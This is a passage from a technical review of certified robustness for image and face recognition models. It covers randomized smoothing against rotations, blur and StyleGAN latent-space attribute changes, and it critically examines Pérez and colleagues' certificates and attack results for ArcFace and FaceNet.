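Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, keep the random rotations and add a second layer of smoothing inside them. The inner layer uses pixel noise to make the model's prediction constant within a pixel distance E. If the interpolation error never exceeds E, it can't change the prediction, and the proof for the random angles holds again. On Restricted ImageNet, a ten-class version of the dataset, they certified 50% of images for rotations up to 30 degrees. But for these large images, they estimated the worst error from ten random angles because a full search took too much computation. They acknowledge that this certificate formally holds only against random attacks.

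Fischer and colleagues also point out that a system such as a passport gate receives only the altered photograph, never the original. This makes no difference with pixel noise, because if a certified ball around the received image is large enough to include the original, both get the same answer. With rotation, turning the received image back does not restore the original, so a certificate around the received image may not include it. Their strictest method computes the set of all originals that could have produced the received image and bounds the resulting error over that set. Their looser method bounds the error in advance on sample images, and the bound should hold for a stated share of new ones.

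Alfarra and colleagues avoid the interpolation error by changing what they certify. Their smoothed model adds the attacker's angle to the random angle, then rotates the original photograph once by the total. Because there is only one interpolation, the angles combine exactly. If the random angle is drawn uniformly between −λ and λ, the certificate covers every rotation up to λ(pA − pB). On ImageNet, they certified 39% of images for rotations up to 10 degrees. The certificate assumes that the attacker can only set the angle inside the program, so it does not cover someone who submits an already rotated image file. For this reason, Alfarra and colleagues say their results are not directly comparable with those of Fischer's and Li's groups.

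For a change such as zoom blur, which smears the picture outwards from its centre, a usable resolving function may not exist. Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GSmooth*, train a second network to imitate the change. This surrogate has the form

T(x, θ) ≈ H(F₁(θ) + F₂(x)),

where F₁ encodes the amount of blur θ, F₂ encodes the image, and H turns their sum into the blurred picture. The smoothed model adds noise with standard deviation σ₁ to θ and further noise with standard deviation σ₂ inside the surrogate, at the point where the two codes meet. When F₁ is linear, the certified radius is

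R = (1/(2M*)) (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)), with M* = max √(1/σ₁² + D²/σ₂²).

D measures how far the surrogate is from being additive, and the maximum is taken over the allowed amounts of blur. If D is zero, M* equals 1/σ₁ and the formula reduces to the ordinary one. The radius shrinks as D grows.

That radius applies to the surrogate. For the real blur, Hao and colleagues prove that the radius shrinks by at most a fraction Aε, where ε is a bound on the surrogate's error and A depends only on the surrogate. The guarantee for the real blur therefore depends on how accurate that bound is. On CIFAR-10 they certified 44.6% of images against zoom blur and 25.0% against defocus blur. Earlier methods could not certify any images against either blur. For rotations up to 10 degrees they certified 65.6%, less than the 70.6% Li's group had certified, probably because that group had derived a bound specifically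 for rotation.

*General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2023) returns to resolvable transformations but replaces the separate derivation for each one with a numerical procedure. The procedure estimates how fast the smoothed model's probabilities can change as the parameters move along a path, then adds up these rates to check whether the leading name can lose its majority. This makes it easier to handle combinations with awkward formulas, such as contrast with gamma correction, which raises every pixel value to a power. On 500 ImageNet photographs, Korzh and colleagues report results comparable to or better than those of their main competitors, and they claim state-of-the-art certificates for contrast with gamma correction and for contrast with translation. The method cannot handle rotation. It also estimates the rates from samples and interpolates between grid points, so errors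 in that step could weaken the guarantee.

These results date from 2020 to 2023 and do not show what current methods can prove. All five groups tested their methods on images of digits or general objects, not on face recognition. The formulas also leave out much of what matters for faces. Rotation here means tilting the picture in its own plane, which the alignment step before ArcFace already partly corrects. A brightness formula changes both cheeks equally, while a lamp to one side lights only one. When a head turns, one ear disappears and the other comes into view, and no formula can reconstruct the hidden ear from a single photograph.

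### Certifying along a line between latent codes

A generative model fills in such missing detail using what it has learned from other images. It produces an image from a latent code, a list of numbers that is usually much shorter than the image. In an autoencoder, an encoder network turns an image into a code, and a decoder network turns the code back into an image.

Mirman and colleagues use an autoencoder to describe a turning head. They encode a photograph as e₁ and its mirror image as e₂. If the head faces left in one, it faces right in the other. Decoding points on the straight line between the codes,

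e₁ + α(e₂ − e₁), for α from 0 to 1,

gives pictures of the head at intermediate angles. The change has a single parameter α, and the task is to prove that a classifier gives the same answer all along the line. In their example the classifier decides whether the person is bald. The images are faces, but the question is about an attribute and not about identity.

The proof follows the line through the decoder and the classifier, one layer at a time. Both networks consist of linear steps and piecewise-linear units, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. A linear step keeps a straight segment straight, and a piecewise-linear unit can only bend it, so the exact output is a chain of straight segments. The analyst could check every segment, but their number can grow exponentially with the number of layers. Mirman and colleagues therefore replace runs of short neighbouring segments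 with a box that contains them all, and track the box by calculating the smallest and largest value each unit can take. Boxes take less computation but include points that the line never reaches. The certificate holds if the classifier gives the same answer on every remaining segment and box, but the check can also fail just because the boxes were too large.

The method can also bound the share of the line on which the answer holds. In a small worked example, a box that accounts for 60% of the line lies entirely on the correct side of the decision boundary and the one remaining segment crosses it, so the answer is guaranteed for at least 60% of the line. Mirman and colleagues call this a probabilistic guarantee, but the bound itself is certain, and the probability describes a random point on the line. All the smoothing methods above are probabilistic in a different sense, because their certificates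 cover every change in the set but have a small chance of being wrong.

Unlike smoothing, the method of Mirman and colleagues certifies the original classifier, with no noise or voting. But the proof has to go through every layer of both networks. They report success with networks of up to nearly 100,000 neurons. The proof also covers only a line, whereas a smoothing certificate covers a region in which several attributes can change together.

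### Smoothing over latent codes

An analyst can combine a generator with smoothing by adding the noise to the latent code. Write G for the generator and z for the code. If an attacker changes the code by δ and the smoothed model adds noise ε, the base model receives

G(z + δ + ε).

The two changes add up before G produces an image, so there is no interpolation error and no need for a resolving function. The proof is the same as for brightness, however complicated the generator is. Pérez and colleagues certified face recognition models this way, using latent space directions for attributes such as pose and age.

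Like the certificate of Alfarra and colleagues, this one assumes that the attacker controls the parameters but not the finished image. This is a serious restriction for face recognition with a camera, because the camera produces a photograph, not a latent code.

### What each kind of set contains

Setting a formula's parameter to zero returns the real photograph exactly, and the analyst can compute and inspect the altered image for any other value. A generator instead decodes the traveller's latent code into a reconstruction that may differ from her photograph, so a certificate for the reconstruction does not automatically apply to the photograph. As the latent code moves further along the line, the generator may also change features that identify her, such as the shape of her nose. The certificate would then prove that the model gives the same name to two faces that a person might judge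 to be different people.

The guarantee also applies only to images that the generator can produce. If the generator never learned to produce a certain kind of glasses or a strong shadow, no certified region in its latent space includes them. A formula has the same limit, but the limit is easier to see because the images produced by, for example, a 10% brightness change are known.

Hao and colleagues close the gap for blur by measuring how far the learned change is from the real one and reducing the radius accordingly. This works for zoom blur because a program can compute the true blurred image for comparison. Bounding the generator's error for the traveller's face would require a real photograph of her at every angle, because a program cannot compute exactly how she would look with her head turned, say, seven degrees to the left.

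## Certifying changes of pose, age, smile and eyeglasses

Pérez and colleagues add their noise to the latent code of StyleGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN) for faces. A GAN learns to turn random codes into images that a second network can't distinguish from real photographs. StyleGAN draws a random code from a normal distribution, converts it into a second code w of 512 numbers, and feeds w into every convolutional layer of the network that produces the face. The certificates apply to changes in w.

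Diffusion models, a newer type of generator, also produce realistic faces. In *Towards Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition*, the 2023 workshop version, Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues explain that they used GANs mainly because GANs have a well-studied latent space and need less computation.

An arbitrary change to w can alter anything about a face, including whose face it is. Pérez and colleagues therefore allow movement in only five directions, one each for pose, age, gender, smile and eyeglasses. Each direction is a list of 512 numbers with length 1. Stacking the five lists as rows gives a matrix V with 5 rows and 512 columns. If δ = (δ₁, …, δ₅) holds the amount of change in each attribute, the new code is

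w + Vᵀδ = w + δ₁v₁ + δ₂v₂ + δ₃v₃ + δ₄v₄ + δ₅v₅.

An attacker who could have searched over 512 numbers now has only five to choose.

### Finding a direction for each attribute

The five directions come from a method that Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *InterFaceGAN*, developed for editing generated faces. It assumes that a flat boundary in the latent space separates, for example, faces with glasses from faces without. If n is the unit vector at right angles to that boundary, the attribute should strengthen in proportion to nᵀw, so adding a multiple of n to the code should add glasses. Shen and colleagues find n as follows:

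1. Generate 500,000 faces from random codes.
2. Score each face for the attribute with a network trained on labelled photographs of celebrities.
3. Keep the codes of the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces. The scores are unreliable for ambiguous cases, such as middle-aged people when the attribute is age.
4. Train a linear classifier on 70% of these codes to separate the two groups.
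5. Take the unit vector at right angles to the classifier's boundary.

The assumption of a flat boundary holds fairly well. Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019) tested it on an older generator, PGGAN, in their earlier conference paper, *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*. Their boundaries sorted more than 95% of held-out extreme faces correctly for every attribute. On 480,000 other faces, accuracy ranged from 75% for age to 90% for pose. The journal version reports that StyleGAN's w codes separate more cleanly than PGGAN's codes.

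The positive directions are turning right, growing older, becoming male, laughing and wearing glasses. None has a natural unit. Moving along the pose direction turns the head gradually, but a pose change of 0.5 doesn't correspond to a fixed number of degrees, because the pose classifier was trained only to tell faces turned left from faces turned right. The eyeglasses direction is also continuous, even though a person either wears glasses or doesn't. In examples from Pérez and colleagues, small moves make glasses change colour, appear or vanish.

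### Why the directions are partly entangled

Older people wear glasses more often than younger people, and a generator trained on photographs learns this pattern. Shen and colleagues found that the correlations between attributes in PGGAN's faces were close to those in its training photographs, and that the directions for changing attributes reflected them too. For example, making a face older could also make it more masculine.

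They measure this entanglement by the cosine of the angle between two directions, n₁ᵀn₂. Suppose it is 0.3 for age and eyeglasses. Moving the code 0.5 along the age direction then also moves it 0.15 along the eyeglasses direction. The remedy is to subtract the shared part and move along

n₁ − (n₁ᵀn₂)n₂,

which is at right angles to n₂ and so, if the attributes really are linear in the code, leaves the second attribute alone.

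This remedy does little for StyleGAN's w codes, because their directions are already almost at right angles. Yet Shen and colleagues found that age and eyeglasses still changed together. They suggest that a linear classifier may not locate the boundaries very accurately in this space, where the codes follow a more complicated distribution than the normal one. Side effects can also be unequal, which a single cosine can't express. In PGGAN, adding glasses made faces look much older, but ageing a face barely affected its glasses.

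Pérez and colleagues list the remaining entanglement as a limitation of their work. The certificates still hold for whatever images the generator produces, but the entanglement makes the attribute names approximate. A certificate for a change in "age" may also cover some images where glasses appear, even though the eyeglasses entry of δ is zero.

### Budgets and the allowed set

An attribute budget is the largest change in one attribute that the analyst assumes preserves the person's identity. Pérez and colleagues set the budgets at 0.5 for pose, 0.5 for age, 0.2 for gender, 0.8 for smile and 0.5 for eyeglasses. They chose these values by inspecting many StyleGAN images to find limits within which the faces were of high quality and "arguably" still showed the original person. They report no experiment in which other people judged whether the identity had changed.

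The budgets are the same for every face, which is a strong simplification. Pérez and colleagues observe that a step along the age direction rapidly changes several features of a child's face but few features of an adult's. Some limit is still necessary. Shen and colleagues found that PGGAN faces stopped looking like the same person when the latent code moved too far from the boundary, and used a distance of 5 as the threshold. The budgets here are far smaller, but distances in the two generators' latent spaces aren't directly comparable.

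A face recognition model is a poor tool for setting the budgets. If the analyst allowed only edits after which such a model still recognizes the face, a similar model would pass the test almost by construction. Shen and colleagues used a face recognition model to compare faces before and after editing, on a scale from 0 (same identity features) to 1. For StyleGAN's w codes, the change was 0.21 for smile, 0.28 for age, 0.37 for eyeglasses, 0.40 for gender and 0.46 for pose. These measurements support giving smile the largest budget, but not giving pose the same budget as age.

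The five budgets don't yet determine which combinations of changes to allow. Pérez and colleagues use an ellipsoid,

δᵀMδ ≤ 1,

where M is a symmetric 5 by 5 matrix. A change that uses the whole pose budget and nothing else should lie exactly on the surface, so 0.5² × M₁₁ = 1, which gives M₁₁ = 4. The same reasoning makes every diagonal entry equal to 1/εᵢ², where εᵢ is the budget for attribute i.

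The entries off the diagonal, which tilt the ellipsoid, are still free. Pérez and colleagues settle them by choosing the ellipsoid with the smallest volume. The volume is proportional to 1/√(det M), so this means making the determinant as large as possible. With two attributes, the determinant is M₁₁M₂₂ − M₁₂², which is largest when M₁₂ = 0, and the same holds with five. A tilted ellipsoid would also break the budgets, because it would allow a pose change above 0.5 whenever another attribute changed by a suitable amount. The result is

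M = diag(1/ε₁², …, 1/ε₅²),

and a change is allowed when the sum of δᵢ²/εᵢ² is at most 1.

Take a face that turns slightly to the right, smiles more and moves some way towards wearing glasses, with δ = (0.3, 0, 0, 0.4, 0.25):

| Attribute | Budget ε | Entry of M | Change δ | δ²/ε² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | 0.5 | 4 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Age | 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gender | 0.2 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Smile | 0.8 | 1.56 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
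| Eyeglasses | 0.5 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The last column adds up to 0.86. The square root of this sum, √(δᵀMδ), is about 0.93, so the change is allowed. Adding a gender change of 0.1, half the budget for that attribute, would raise the square root to 1.05 and put the face outside the set.

The ellipsoid is much stricter than five separate limits. If all five attributes change by the same fraction of their budgets, each can use at most 45% of its budget. The ellipsoid fills about 16% of the volume of the box defined by the separate limits. The stricter limit is reasonable if several moderate changes together disguise a person more than one does, but the budgets alone don't show how quickly the effects add up.

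### The smoothed model

Write G for StyleGAN, f for the face recognition model and F(w) = f(G(w)) for the two in sequence. The noise is a list ξ of five random numbers, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and covariance matrix Σ. In their Definition 1, Pérez and colleagues define the smoothed model as the average

g(w, p) = E[F(w + Vᵀ(p + ξ))].

Here p is a change already made to the face, and p = 0 gives the original. Each of the 10,000 samples requires running both networks, because StyleGAN has to generate a new face before the face recognition model can process it.

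The definition requires f to return a probability for each identity. ArcFace and FaceNet return embeddings, so using them as f means converting the similarities between embeddings into probabilities. Pérez and colleagues state that f produces these probabilities, but they don't give the conversion in their main text or appendix.

The omission matters if the analyst averages probabilities, as the definition requires. A common conversion, softmax, multiplies each similarity by a scale factor s, takes the exponential and divides by the total over the gallery. Suppose a face has similarity 0.9 to its own entry and 0 to each of 99,999 others. With s = 1, its own entry's probability is about 0.002%, and the procedure that bounds only the top-ranked entry's probability would issue no certificate. With s = 20, the probability is 99.8%, although the embeddings and the ranking are the same.

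If the analyst instead counts how often each identity ranks first across the noisy faces, as Cohen and colleagues do, the scale has no effect because it never changes their ranking. Anyone reproducing the certificates would need to know which version the experiments used.

### The guarantee and its proof

Let pA be the probability that g(w, p) assigns to its leading identity, and pB the probability of the runner-up. Proposition 1 of Pérez and colleagues states that the leading identity for g(w, p + δ) is the same for every δ that satisfies

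√(δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ) ≤ ½ (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

This is the ellipsoid condition that Eiras and colleagues proved for smoothing with unequal noise, and the proof consists of showing that it applies. Hold w fixed and define

h(q) = F(w + Vᵀq).

The function h takes the amounts of change in the five attributes and returns a probability for each identity. The 512 numbers of w and the pixels of the image are now internal to h. By definition, g(w, p) is the average of h over normal noise centred at p. It is therefore an ordinary smoothed model with five inputs, and the theorem on unequal noise applies.

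The argument does not depend on what the rows of V mean, and Pérez and colleagues point out that the result holds for any matrix V. It would therefore hold for five directions chosen at random, but the certificate would then describe changes that nobody could name.

The appendix also defines a version of the smoothed model that takes only a latent code,

ĝ(w) = E[F(w + Vᵀξ)],

and gives it the same certificate on the condition that V has an inverse. A matrix with 5 rows and 512 columns has none, so the printed proof doesn't cover the case used in the experiments. The conclusion still holds, because ĝ(w + Vᵀδ) equals g(w, δ) and Proposition 1 applies to the latter. This version also makes it clear that a single choice of Σ gives one smoothed model for all latent codes. Two certificates issued with the same Σ therefore can't contradict each other, unlike certificates for which the analyst chooses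 the noise separately for each face.

The experiments use a gallery of generated faces, with one image per identity, and the model succeeds if it matches the altered face to its unaltered original. For one latent code w, one gallery and one choice of Σ, the certificate shows that the smoothed combination of StyleGAN and the face recognition model ranks the same gallery entry first for every δ in the ellipsoid. Because the analyst estimates pA by sampling, this holds with 99.9% confidence. Like any smoothing certificate, it doesn't cover the face recognition model on its own.

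### Comparing the certified region with the budget

The set of changes that the analyst wants to cover and the set that the proof does cover are separate ellipsoids. The budgets determine the first through M. The noise and the model's answers determine the second through Σ, pA and pB. Pérez and colleagues give the two the same shape by choosing

Σ = σM⁻¹,

which makes the noise largest in the attributes with the largest budgets. In this formula σ multiplies the variance, not the standard deviation, so the noise in attribute i has a standard deviation of √σ times its budget. Substituting Σ into Proposition 1 gives

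√(δᵀMδ) ≤ √σ × ½ (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

The left side must be at most 1 for an allowed change, so the certificate covers the whole budget exactly when the right side is at least 1.

With σ = 1, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the right side is 1.28. The certified region is the budget ellipsoid enlarged 1.28 times, extending to 0.64 in pose, age and eyeglasses, 0.26 in gender and 1.03 in smile. With σ = 0.25 and the same probabilities, the right side is 0.64. The region then extends to 0.32 in pose, age and eyeglasses, 0.13 in gender and 0.51 in smile, so it does not cover the whole budget. The example change, at 0.93, is inside only the first region.

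Pérez and colleagues also tried equal noise in all five attributes, which gives a ball instead of an ellipsoid. A ball fits these budgets badly because it needs a radius of 0.8 to cover the smile budget, and would then include gender changes up to four times their budget. The largest ball that stays inside the budget ellipsoid has a radius of 0.2. The ball with the same volume as the ellipsoid has a radius of 0.46, but a certificate of that size would still leave out large smile changes, and pose changes between 0.46 and 0.5.

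For the matched ellipsoids, the table shows the consequences of each σ that Pérez and colleagues tried. The third column gives the probability the leading identity needs for a certificate to cover the whole budget, if the runner-up has all the remaining probability. The last column gives the share of noisy faces whose change is within the budget. This share is calculated from the chi-squared distribution with five degrees of freedom, which describes the sum of five squared normal variables.

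| σ | Region relative to budget (pA = 0.9, pB = 0.1) | Share needed to cover the budget | Noisy faces within the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.64 | 97.7% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 92.1% | 15% |
| 0.75 | 1.11 | 87.6% | 7% |
| 1 | 1.28 | 84.1% | 4% |
| 2 | 1.81 | 76.0% | 0.8% |
| 2.5 | 2.03 | 73.6% | 0.5% |

More noise lowers the share that the leading identity needs, but it also adds more faces to the average from outside the set the analyst assumed to be safe. At σ = 1, about 96% of the noisy faces exceed the budget. If the budgets correctly mark where identity starts to change, some of those faces may look like somebody else, and a model may be correct to give them another name. Each such answer lowers pA and shrinks the certified region, even if the model makes no mistake on any face within the budget.

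## What attacks and certificates found for ArcFace and FaceNet

Pérez and colleagues tested three publicly available face recognition models: ArcFace, a FaceNet trained on the CASIA-WebFace photo collection, and a FaceNet trained on the larger VGGFace2 collection. The gallery held one StyleGAN image for each of 100,000 fictional people. The researchers attacked 5,000 of these faces and certified 500. Certification is slow because each face needs 10,100 runs of the model at every noise level. With 11 noise levels and three models, even 500 faces take about 167 million runs.

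Each altered face has to match its own original. Before any alteration the two images are identical, so every model starts at 100%. An ordinary recognition test is harder, because it compares two different photographs of the same person.

### Attacks within the budget

The main attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which works as follows:

1. Start from a random change inside the budget ellipsoid.
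2. Use the model's gradient to find the small adjustment to the five attributes that does most to push it away from the right identity, and make that adjustment.
3. If the result is outside the ellipsoid, replace it with the nearest point of the ellipsoid.
4. Repeat for a set number of iterations, then restart from a new random change.

The third step replaces each entry δᵢ with δᵢ/(1 + λ/εᵢ²), where εᵢ is the attribute's budget and λ is the number that puts the result on the surface. Attributes with smaller budgets shrink by a larger proportion. For example, a change that uses the full pose budget (0.5) and the full gender budget (0.2) becomes 0.43 in pose and 0.10 in gender.

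With 10 iterations and 10 restarts, the attack broke between 15% and 29% of the faces. Pérez and colleagues also scaled the whole budget up and down:

| Model | Faces broken, of 5,000 | Robust accuracy | At a quarter of the budget | At eight times the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 753 | 84.9% | 98.3% | 4.1% |
| FaceNet (CASIA) | 1,154 | 76.9% | 95.4% | 12.6% |
| FaceNet (VGGFace2) | 1,449 | 71.0% | 93.3% | 7.3% |

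Each successful attack produces a definite mismatch that anyone can reproduce, but the mismatch is a mistake only if the altered face still shows the same person. In a random sample of successful attacks on ArcFace, Pérez and colleagues found some that they call failure cases, mostly involving children or original faces that StyleGAN had generated with visible defects.

At a quarter of the budget, the attack still broke about 85 faces for ArcFace and 335 for the weaker FaceNet. These failures are harder to dismiss because the changes are small, at most 0.125 for pose and 0.05 for gender. At eight times the budget, ArcFace drops from first place to last. But a change that large can turn the face into somebody else's, so a model may be right to stop matching it, and the ranking at that budget is weak evidence of which model is more robust.

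Pérez and colleagues also ran the attack with only one attribute free to change. The table gives the robust accuracy in each case:

| Model | Pose | Age | Gender | Smile | Eyeglasses | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 99.4% | 98.9% | 100% | 99.9% | 95.6% | 84.9% |
| FaceNet (CASIA) | 99.1% | 95.9% | 99.3% | 99.2% | 88.7% | 76.9% |
| FaceNet (VGGFace2) | 98.4% | 93.8% | 98.7% | 98.6% | 86.2% | 71.0% |

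Attacks on single attributes fooled ArcFace on at most 6.2% of the faces in total, but an attack that could combine attributes fooled it on 15.1%. For at least 8.9% of the faces, therefore, the attack succeeded only by combining attributes. The same subtraction gives at least 5.3% and 4.7% for the two FaceNet models. Separate certificates for each of the five attributes would not cover these failures.

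### Attack strength and gallery size

Robust accuracy under attack also depends on how hard the attacker tries. For ArcFace, Pérez and colleagues varied both settings of the attack:

| Iterations | 1 restart | 5 restarts | 10 restarts | 20 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2% | 96.8% | 95.0% | 93.2% |
| 5 | 95.0% | 87.8% | 85.8% | 84.3% |
| 10 | 94.1% | 86.1% | 84.5% | 83.4% |
| 20 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 83.8% | 83.0% |

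ArcFace appears almost perfectly robust when the attack uses only one iteration and one restart. Going from 10 iterations and 10 restarts to 20 of each takes four times the computation, and the attack succeeds on another 1.5% of the faces. The gains are shrinking but haven't stopped, and Pérez and colleagues suspect that better tuning would find more failures. ArcFace's true robust accuracy on these faces is therefore at most 83.0%.

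Robust accuracy also depends on the size of the gallery. Pérez and colleagues attacked the same 5,000 faces in galleries ranging from 5,000 to a million people, and report that robust accuracy fell from around 85% to around 70%. These figures loosely summarize three models, since ArcFace alone still scored 84.9% with 100,000 people. A decline is expected because adding people to a gallery never removes a wrong match that already beats the right one, and it may add a closer lookalike. An operator with a small gallery could therefore see far fewer failures than the operator of a national database, even with the same model and perturbation budget. Pérez and colleagues report certificates only for the standard gallery, so nobody knows how quickly those would shrink as the gallery grew.

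Attack results barely changed between samples of 1,000 and 20,000 faces, so 5,000 faces are enough. The certification results are less precise because they come from 500 faces, which gives a standard error of about 2 percentage points when certified accuracy is near 50%.

### Searching for the smallest change

The second attack, fast adaptive boundary (FAB), has no fixed budget. It searches for the smallest change δ that makes the model wrong. The size of a change is √(δᵀMδ), and changes of size 1 lie on the surface of the budget ellipsoid.

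FAB found a change to each of the 5,000 faces that caused an error, for every model. But only 3 of these changes were within the budget for ArcFace, 10 for FaceNet (CASIA) and 13 for FaceNet (VGGFace2). The average sizes were 3.17, 2.68 and 2.44, respectively, so a typical change was two to three times the budget.

FAB alone would give ArcFace a robust accuracy of 99.9%. But PGD had already broken 753 of the faces within the budget, so FAB missed a smaller change for at least 750 of them. FAB's average of 3.17 is therefore only an upper bound on how much a typical face has to change before ArcFace fails.

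Part of the reason is that FAB had to target particular wrong identities. The version that considers every identity takes too much computation when there are 100,000, so Pérez and colleagues gave it 10 targets per face. With 10 restarts, going from one target to 20 halved the average size of the perturbations FAB found for ArcFace, from 5.6 to 2.8. More iterations barely helped, and they conclude that the steps of their adapted FAB are probably "sub-optimal".

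Another sign that FAB's search was weak is that combining attributes helped it little, while it helped PGD much more. FAB's average perturbation size for ArcFace was 3.4 when it could change only the pose and 3.17 when it could change all five attributes.

FAB's images also give reason to doubt the budget itself. Some altered faces look much like the original despite a large measured change, while others look quite different after a small one. Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that their distance measure may poorly reflect how much a person's identity appears to change.

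### The average certified regions

To summarise the certificates, Pérez and colleagues report the average certified radius, which counts a misidentified face as zero. For the ellipsoids they average the proxy radius, the radius of a ball with the same volume. The budget ellipsoid has a proxy radius of its own:

(0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5)^(1/5) ≈ 0.457.

Since the noise has the same proportions as the budget, each certified ellipsoid is an enlarged or shrunken copy of the budget ellipsoid. Dividing its proxy radius by 0.457 gives the scale:

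| Model | Average radius, ball | Average proxy radius, ellipsoid | Ellipsoid relative to budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 0.67 | 0.56 | 1.22 |
| FaceNet (CASIA) | 0.58 | 0.49 | 1.07 |
| FaceNet (VGGFace2) | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.96 |

The models rank in the same order under certification as under both attacks. The certified balls are larger on average than the ellipsoids, which Pérez and colleagues attribute to a possibly poor choice of noise shape. Eiras and colleagues had warned that a fixed ellipsoid could do much worse than a ball, and their own method adjusts the shape for each input. The amount of noise also differed between the two shapes. The strongest equal noise, used for the balls, had a standard deviation of 1 in every attribute, while the strongest matched noise, used for the ellipsoids, had a geometric mean standard deviation of about 0.72. More noise allows larger certificates,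 so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of shape.

A certified region can also have more volume than another but cover less of the budget. ArcFace's average ball, with a radius of 0.67, has more volume than its average ellipsoid but doesn't contain the whole budget, because the smile budget extends to 0.8. An ellipsoid with a proxy radius of 0.56 contains the whole budget with some margin. Eiras and colleagues therefore call one certificate superior to another only if its region contains the other's, and they use volume as a separate measure of size.

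### Low certified accuracy despite a large average

Pérez and colleagues describe certified accuracy within the "identity-preserving region" as remarkably low. This is hard to reconcile with ArcFace's average certified ellipsoid, which is larger than the budget.

Both can be true if the certificates vary widely between faces. An average proxy radius of 0.56 could mean that every face has a radius of 0.56 and a certificate for the whole budget. It could also mean that 40% of faces have a radius of 1.4 and the rest have no certificate, in which case certified accuracy for the whole budget would be 40%. If no face has a radius above 1.4, where the plotted axis ends, the average guarantees only that at least 11% of ArcFace's faces have a certificate for the whole budget.

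Pérez and colleagues mark the identity-preserving region on both of their plots but don't state in the text the value at which it ends. For the matched ellipsoids, the natural value is 0.457. For the balls, it could be 0.2 (inside the budget), 0.457 (equal volume) or 0.8 (covering the budget), so whether certified accuracy is "remarkably low" for the balls depends partly on which value is used.

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, explain why such averages are hard to interpret. The radius grows very steeply as pA, the share of noisy copies given the leading name, approaches 1. Raising pA from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy input adds as much to the average as raising it from 0 to 0.76 on a hard one. They warn that a face recognition model could have a high average while never learning some difficult faces.

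The average also depends on the number of noise samples. Sun and colleagues compare a useless model and a good one on a task with two equally common classes. The useless model always gives the same answer regardless of noise, so it is right half the time. The good model is right on every input, with a pA of 0.9. At a noise level of 1, the useless model has the higher average with 50 samples (0.565 against 0.544), the lower with 100, and the higher again with 200. With the 10,000 samples that Pérez and colleagues used, the useless model would average about 1.60 and the good one about 1.23.

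### Curves that combine several models

At each radius, the certified accuracy curves show the best result from any noise level, so a curve may not match any single smoothed model. Sun and colleagues still recommend this practice for an analyst who first picks a radius that matters and then looks for the noise level with the highest certified accuracy there.

An operator has to choose one noise level and keep it. ArcFace's reported average radius of 0.67 is an upper limit on the average for any one of the five noise levels used to compute it. The reported certified accuracy at the edge of the budget is also an upper limit for any single noise level. The useful figure for an operator would be certified accuracy at 0.457 for each noise level, which Pérez and colleagues don't report.

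### Whether low certificates mean that stronger attacks would succeed

Pérez and colleagues conclude from the low certified accuracy that "certification demonstrates these models can be fooled by stronger attacks". This doesn't follow, because failing to certify a face doesn't prove that some perturbation of it fools the model.

A model can recognise every face within the budget, so that no attack there can succeed, and still get a small certificate, because the certificate also depends on the model's predictions outside the budget. A more discriminating model could therefore get a smaller certificate. With matched noise at σ = 1, about 96% of the noisy faces are outside the budget. If the model gives the original name to 60% of those, pA is about 0.61 and the certified region is 0.29 times the size of the budget. To get a certificate for the whole budget, the model would have to give the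 original name to about 84% of them.

Adding equal noise to all five attributes makes this worse, because the noise isn't scaled down to fit the small gender budget. The share of noisy faces within the budget falls from roughly a quarter at a noise level of 0.25 to 2% at 0.5 and 0.1% at 1.

The statistical procedure can shrink the certificates further. Pérez and colleagues describe estimating pA but not the runner-up's share, which suggests they assumed the runner-up gets all the remaining votes. In a gallery of 100,000 people, those votes may be spread over many names. Suppose the right name gets 70% and no other gets more than 5%. At σ = 1, the full formula gives a region 1.08 times the size of the budget, while the formula that uses only pA gives one 0.52 times the size.

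The certificates also cover only the smoothed model, while PGD attacked ArcFace itself. An attack can succeed by finding a small region of perturbations where ArcFace fails, even if those failures are too rare to change the smoothed model's averaged output. The smoothed model might therefore have a valid certificate for some of the faces on which PGD broke ArcFace. A low certificate for the smoothed model also does not set an upper limit on ArcFace's robustness.

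Doubling the attack's iterations and restarts lowered ArcFace's robust accuracy from 84.5% to 83.0%, so stronger attacks can fool it more often. How much further its accuracy could fall is unknown, because the certificates give no lower limit for the original network. The smoothed models have certificates, but Pérez and colleagues didn't attack them. Attacking and certifying the same smoothed ArcFace, as Li's group did for image formulas, would show whether its low certified accuracy comes from real failures or from a loose proof.

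## Certificates for embeddings and match decisions

Pérez and colleagues certify which name a model picks from a fixed list of 100,000. A passport gate only compares two photographs, so it doesn't produce the vote shares across names that the class-based theorem requires.

Researchers have tried averaging the embedding over noise, voting on the match decision, and building networks whose output can change only slowly as the input changes. They tested these methods against arbitrary changes to pixels or sound samples, so the methods need a further step to cover changes in pose or glasses.

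### Averaging the embedding

The first of these ideas comes from few-shot learning, in which a model sorts images into classes after seeing only a few examples of each. Enrolling a person from one or two photographs is a task of the same kind. Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2022), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning*, replace the embedding f(x) with its average over noisy copies of the input,

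g(x) = E[f(x + ε)], where ε is normal noise with standard deviation σ.

Each f(x + ε) has length 1. The average is shorter than 1 when the noisy copies disagree.

The guarantee depends on how fast g can move. If x moves in a direction v of length 1, g changes at the rate

E[f(x + ε)(ε·v)] / σ².

Because f always has length 1, the length of this expression is at most the average of |ε·v| divided by σ². The number ε·v is a normal variable with standard deviation σ, and its average absolute value is σ√(2/π). The Lipschitz constant of g is therefore at most

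L = √(2/π) / σ ≈ 0.80/σ.

Neither the number of pixels nor the length of the embedding appears in this bound.

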